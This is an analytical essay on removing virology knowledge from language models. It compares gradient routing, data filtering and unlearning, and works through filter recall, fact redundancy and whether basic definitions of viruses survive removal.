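But the same check casts some doubt on filtering's low score of 0.82 on the subjects it kept, in the comparison at 800 million weights. The baseline always used mixed sums, and an ordinary model of 200 million weights that did not use them scored only 0.76 on the specialist subjects. That difference may partly explain filtering's low score. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's better score in that comparison to learning from all four specialist subjects, which may be right but is not the only possible explanation.

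### Untested in a finished product

Neither AE Studio nor Anthropic has used GRAM in a production model, and Anthropic says it may never do so. A production model would be far larger than 5 billion weights, and the extra modules would complicate training and use.

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues did not test this step and do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. For instance, if the virology module is off while the model trains on instruction data that mentions viruses, the core could learn from that data.

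Loss is the only measure used. It usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks, but two models with a ratio of 0.69 on virology could have lost knowledge of different parts of the subject.

The most basic difficulty is entanglement. Roland and colleagues ask whether general biology and virology might be too closely related for any method, including filtering, to separate them. Their experiments can hardly settle this, because they group biology with the rest of the general text, which includes billions of tokens of code and web pages on every school subject. If switching off the virology module made the model noticeably worse at immunology or cell biology, the score for general text might barely move.

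## One definitional sentence about viruses and the general text that teaches it

Roland and colleagues average the losses they report for GRAM over whole papers, so the averages do not show which words a model has become worse at predicting. In an appendix, however, they take one short definitional sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and measure how far the loss at each token rises above the baseline's after removing that field from the model.

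The virology sentence defines latency, the dormant state of the virus that causes most cold sores, as a state in which the virus makes one particular RNA molecule and no protein. A medical student might have to learn this, but few newspaper readers will come across it.

### Which words become harder to predict

The appendix shows the sentence once for a model that never trained on the specialist papers, and twice each for GRAM, LoRA and MaxEnt, once with virology removed and once with it kept. A token is white where its loss is about the same as the baseline's, and redder where the gap is larger.

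With virology removed, the loss rose sharply at "latency", "expression" and "viral" but hardly changed at grammatical words and general vocabulary. With virology kept, the loss at those three terms was again close to the baseline's. The other two sentences showed the same pattern, with large rises at "fission" in one and "misclassify" in the other. All three methods produced this pattern, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

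The shading shows where in a sentence the loss rises, but not by how much. Roland and colleagues set the scale separately for each sentence, with full red marking the 90th percentile of the filtered model's increases. They chose the sentences as illustrations and base their quantitative claims on the averages. But if rises are usually this concentrated, a hypothetical average rise of 0.13 could come from a rise of 1.3 at one token in ten. The model would then give those tokens about 27% of the probability it gave them before.

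Roland and colleagues conclude that removal mostly affects a sparse set of specialist terms, and that the effect lies in the part of the model that a developer can switch off. Their examples support the first conclusion, at least for specialist sentences. The second is doubtful for MaxEnt, because it has no such part and brief retraining mostly undoes its effect. A word can therefore turn red even though the weights still contain the relevant knowledge.

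The paper draws no conclusion about basic definitions, but the example suggests one. "Viral" is an everyday word that must have appeared many times in the web pages used to train the core. A high loss at "viral" probably means that the word was hard to predict at that point in a technical statement, not that it was new to the model. General text teaches both the words in "A virus multiplies only inside living cells" and the connection between them, so removing the virology papers should barely raise the loss at "living cells". The appendix includes no such sentence, so this is a prediction, but anyone with the trained models could easily check it.

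### A definition that turns up everywhere

Encyclopedias state outright that viruses need a host cell, and schoolbooks say so in simpler words. Health advice often only implies it, for instance by saying that antibiotics do not work against a cold because viruses lack the structures that antibiotics attack. During an epidemic, newspapers write that the virus "hijacks" cells. Even a page on computer security, which a virology filter should keep, may mention that computer viruses got their name because, like biological ones, they need a host to spread.

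The volume of such text could easily match that of the specialist papers. GRAM's general training data includes 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages. If only 0.3% of these tokens concern viruses, they come to

0.003 × 13.4 billion = 40.2 million tokens

which is as much text as all the labelled virology papers together. The true share is unknown and may well be higher. In the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues searched, about 1% of web documents seemed to contain advanced biology of the kind they wanted to remove, a wider subject than virology but one that leaves out simple explanations. At 1%, the core would read 134 million tokens about viruses from the web.

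The web text would also be far more repetitive, because pages for the public repeat a few basic facts while research papers cover thousands of separate findings. Suppose the 40 million tokens make up 40,000 pages, and one page in twenty says in some form that viruses need a host cell. That fact would then appear 2,000 times in the training data.

Variety in the training text helps a model learn a fact, as repetition does. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted new facts into the training of a model with 7 billion weights. The model forgot them along a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and it tended to forget paraphrased facts more slowly than facts repeated word for word. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on one repeated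 sentence often gave answers that were only roughly right, scoring 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Models trained on varied examples did better on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training text presents the definition of a virus in this varied way, but not a detail from a single paper.

### What a filter with 98% recall leaves behind

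The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% on their test set, which sounds like almost complete removal. For a fact that occurs often, it may not be. Suppose a corpus contains n independent statements of a fact, and a filter catches each one with a probability of 0.98. Then

average number left = n × 0.02

chance that none is left = 0.98ⁿ

| Statements in the corpus | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
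|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

The filter that probably removes every trace of a detail found in five papers will almost certainly miss some statements of a common fact. It would need a recall of 99.86% to have an even chance of removing all 500 statements of that fact.

Websites copy from one another, so real statements are not independent. If the 500 statements are ten texts with 50 copies each, the filter presumably catches either all the copies of a text or none. The chance that no statements remain then rises to 82%, but the average number left is still ten, because each text the filter misses leaves 50 copies in the corpus.

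More importantly, the model overestimates how much filters remove. It applies the 98% recall to every statement of the fact, but O'Brien and colleagues measured that recall on documents with specialist content. The filter is not designed to catch a definition in a news story, so leaving one in the corpus does not count as an error.

Suppose that 100 of the 500 statements are in specialist papers and 400 are on ordinary web pages. The filter removes 98 of the statements in papers, but it removes only the web pages that contain specialist terms. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of all web pages, and at that rate it would remove about 34 of the 400. That leaves about 368 statements instead of ten. Pages about viruses probably contain more blocked terms than the average page, so the true number may be much lower. But even if the filter removed half of the 400 web pages, 202 statements would remain.

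### How many statements are enough

Whether the difference between ten remaining statements and 368 matters depends on how often a model must encounter a fact to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured this directly by inserting invented facts, which no other text could teach, into the training data of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

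If a virus definition followed this curve, a small model would learn rather little from ten remaining statements, so a filter could work without catching every one. With 368 remaining, however, the model would already be past the steepest part of the curve. The difference depends almost entirely on whether the filter also targets ordinary pages.

There is no fixed threshold, though. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a function of how many times a model has encountered a fact, and argues against looking for the moment the model learned it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, and that this relationship appeared early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same general tendency in a model with a billion weights, but that model also learned 8% of the facts that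 occurred at most ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than 1,000 times.

These frequencies are uncertain. In natural text, researchers usually count how often the relevant names occur, and a page can mention both Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that such overcounting may be why facts in natural corpora seem to need more exposures than invented ones. For a definition, the count could be too high or too low, because most pages with the word "virus" don't define it but many hint at the definition.

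### Documents that teach without stating the fact

A developer could delete every sentence that states a particular fact, retrain the model and test whether it can still produce that fact. *Under the Influence* also reports experiments of this kind. For facts that link two things, such as a country and its capital, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both. If one of the two was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned only that one.

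Accuracy on the facts that the corpus supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model, and from 18.8% to 15.1% in a model trained on a different corpus. The drop in the Wikipedia model was small partly because gains offset some of the losses. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first Wikipedia model got right, the retrained one got 261 wrong, or about 40%, but it also got about 160 right that the first had missed. In one case, deleting the sentences about Warsaw seems to have stopped the model from giving Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the losses and gains must be chance.

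About 60% of the known facts therefore survived the deletion of nearly every sentence that could have stated them. Some may be lucky guesses, because a model that has seen "Paris" in many sentences about capitals will favour it as an answer, whatever the country. Others may follow from related facts, and the search may have missed sentences with unusual spellings.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two partly trained models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and repeated a short stretch of training with some documents replaced. They tested facts that each model had originally learned by the end of that stretch. Replacing all documents that mentioned both halves of a fact lowered accuracy, but left it 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced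 every document that mentioned either half. This meant changing between 17% and 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% when they replaced only those that mentioned both halves.

A definition has no neat pair of names to search for, so another of their experiments comes closer to it. They took questions from school and university exams, used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question, and replaced those documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ordinary training and after training with the replacements:

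| Question set | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8 → 76.0 | 84.8 → 46.8 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 → 70.2 | 78.0 → 65.3 | 27.6 |
| SciQ (science) | 89.8 → 48.3 | 80.6 → 50.6 | 25.0 |

The scores start high because the questions were chosen from those the models had just learned to answer. Removing the most relevant documents clearly lowered the scores, but they all stayed well above those in the last column. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that some of the remaining knowledge may come from earlier training documents, which were left unchanged. Their experiments covered only brief, early periods of training. The results show that relevant documents help a model learn a fact, but not how much the model would know if those documents had been missing from the start.

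Results from influence functions suggest the same thing. *Under the Influence* cites a finding from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. It also cites earlier work in which keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding documents that state a fact. Either the estimates are poor or many influential documents do not state the fact, and probably both are true to some extent.

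### Hiding the names

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes deleting every Persian sentence that mentions the subject of a fact, because deleting only the sentences that also mention the answer leaves other contexts from which a model might learn it. For a virus definition, the equivalent would be deleting every sentence with the word "virus", including those in news, school health pages and computing manuals.

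*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that removing enough of a subject from the training text can keep a model from learning it, even if some of it remains. Its researchers replaced the names of people, places and other entities throughout the text. Judging by a check of 50 documents, they caught about 87% of the names, yet models of every size answered factual questions hardly better than by guessing.

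But the names that remained tended to be rare, so each probably supported few facts. A virology filter, by contrast, would be most likely to leave the most common statements. A definition also depends less on names. Hiding "Paris" and "France" removes most of what a sentence about the French capital can teach, but a sentence about something tiny that enters a cell and makes the cell copy it can teach a good deal about viruses without using the word.

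A capable model can combine such hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. It had already learned about Paris and its location in pretraining, so it matched the distances to a familiar place rather than learning about a new one. Much the same would hold for viruses, since a filtered model would still have learned about cells, infection and parasites.

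### Removing one source among millions

Redundancy in the data has a counterpart in the weights. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia in which each article had its own combination of removable neurons. No training rule specified where each fact should be stored, but interference during training separated them.

Each removable neuron is active on only about one article in 80, while the shared neurons are active on all of them. After the model learns a fact from one article, the next articles soon change the shared neurons in other ways, but the removable neurons keep what they learned for longer. The fact is therefore stored in the removable neurons first, and training then does little to store it in the shared ones, as in absorption. When thousands of articles repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons, so it is stored there.

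If this account is right, the definition of a virus will inevitably be stored in weights shared across all subjects. Switching off the article on viruses removes what appears only in that article, and even switching off every virology article would leave the definition in the shared neurons.

Facts that several articles share survived, which is consistent with this account. But two standard unlearning methods that Ghosal and colleagues tried for comparison damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

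However, their test of individual facts does not cover definitions, because it used only sentences with at least two named entities, and "A virus multiplies only inside living cells" has none. A definition would probably behave like the other shared facts, but nobody has checked.

The model went through Wikipedia seven times and learned many facts that appear in only one article. Seven is far below the 300 exposures in the experiment with invented facts. The two results need not conflict, because the models and tests differ and the Wikipedia model was nearly three times as large. But they suggest caution about assuming that ten leftover statements are harmless.

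### Facts and domains as units of removal

Roland and colleagues say that they isolate a few broad capabilities in models of many sizes, whereas Ghosal and colleagues isolate a very large number of individual facts at one model size. GRAM also limits how often restricted text can change the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues' method has no such limit and relies on interference to keep the facts separate.

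The second method removes what a model learned from a particular source, such as a Wikipedia article. Its standard of success is clear, because the altered model should match one that never trained on that source. But the method is better suited to a publisher who wants a book removed than to a developer worried about biosecurity.

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues used larger sources. They sorted general web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more. With the neurons for the books switched off, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never trained on them, and relearned them at a similar pace. When a standard unlearning method removed the books instead, fewer than ten steps of further training undid the removal. Virology could also form a cluster, but basic facts about viruses would appear in clusters on health,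 schools and news as well, unlike the many names and events that are unique to the Harry Potter books.

Working with whole domains spares the developer from listing every fact, but someone has to decide where each domain ends. GRAM's labels limit the domain to a collection of papers. Widening it to include every page that explains what a virus is would also bring in much of elementary biology and medicine. Ghosal and colleagues note that their method cannot handle requests that do not match a source defined before training, so it could not handle a request to remove a single definition.

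### Does a definition need removing?

One may object that none of this matters. For nearly all purposes, this objection seems right, and a developer has no reason to search for definitions. Schoolchildren learn what a virus is, the fact gives nobody a dangerous ability, and a model that explains vaccines to patients has to know it. When the unlearning method of Li and colleagues removed introductory virology along with the specialist material, the loss of the introductory material was damage, not a success.

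Definitions could still matter indirectly, because other reasoning builds on them. *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) tested whether models can combine a statement in the prompt with a fact learned in training. To decide whether a whale has a belly button, a model might be given the statement that mammals have belly buttons, but it has to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal. Similarly, a model given the statement that a drug attacks cell walls can infer that the drug won't work on viruses only if it has learned that viruses have no cell walls. Basic facts may therefore help a model use specialist text in the prompt.

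For virology, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The whale experiment shows that class facts can support an inference, but it used an early model trained for such tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about specialist abstracts in the prompt, which fits the idea but may only show that the models could read. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in their elementary virology. Because so many documents teach the definition, it would be hard to produce such a pair without also changing much of what the models know about biology. If definitions do support reasoning, they support the medical student's reasoning as much as anyone's, so removing them would do about as much harm as good.

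There is a better case for worrying that elementary knowledge distorts tests of removal. On multiple-choice questions, a model can use it to rule out wrong answers. Suppose basic biology eliminates two of the four options on one question in five. A model without any specialist knowledge would then score

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%

instead of 25%. Some of the nine or ten points by which the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues beat chance on questions without obvious shortcuts could come from this, and some from clues in the wording of the options.

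Loss has a similar problem because general text also helps a model predict virology papers. We don't know how much of that help comes from basic facts about viruses, and we can't work it out from the token-by-token shading, since a white token may reflect knowledge of grammar, elementary biology or both.

Removal of virology knowledge can look incomplete because the model still knows harmless basics, or thorough because the removal destroyed them. Scoring definitional and specialist questions separately, and comparing the scores with those of a model trained on filtered text, would help a developer distinguish these cases.
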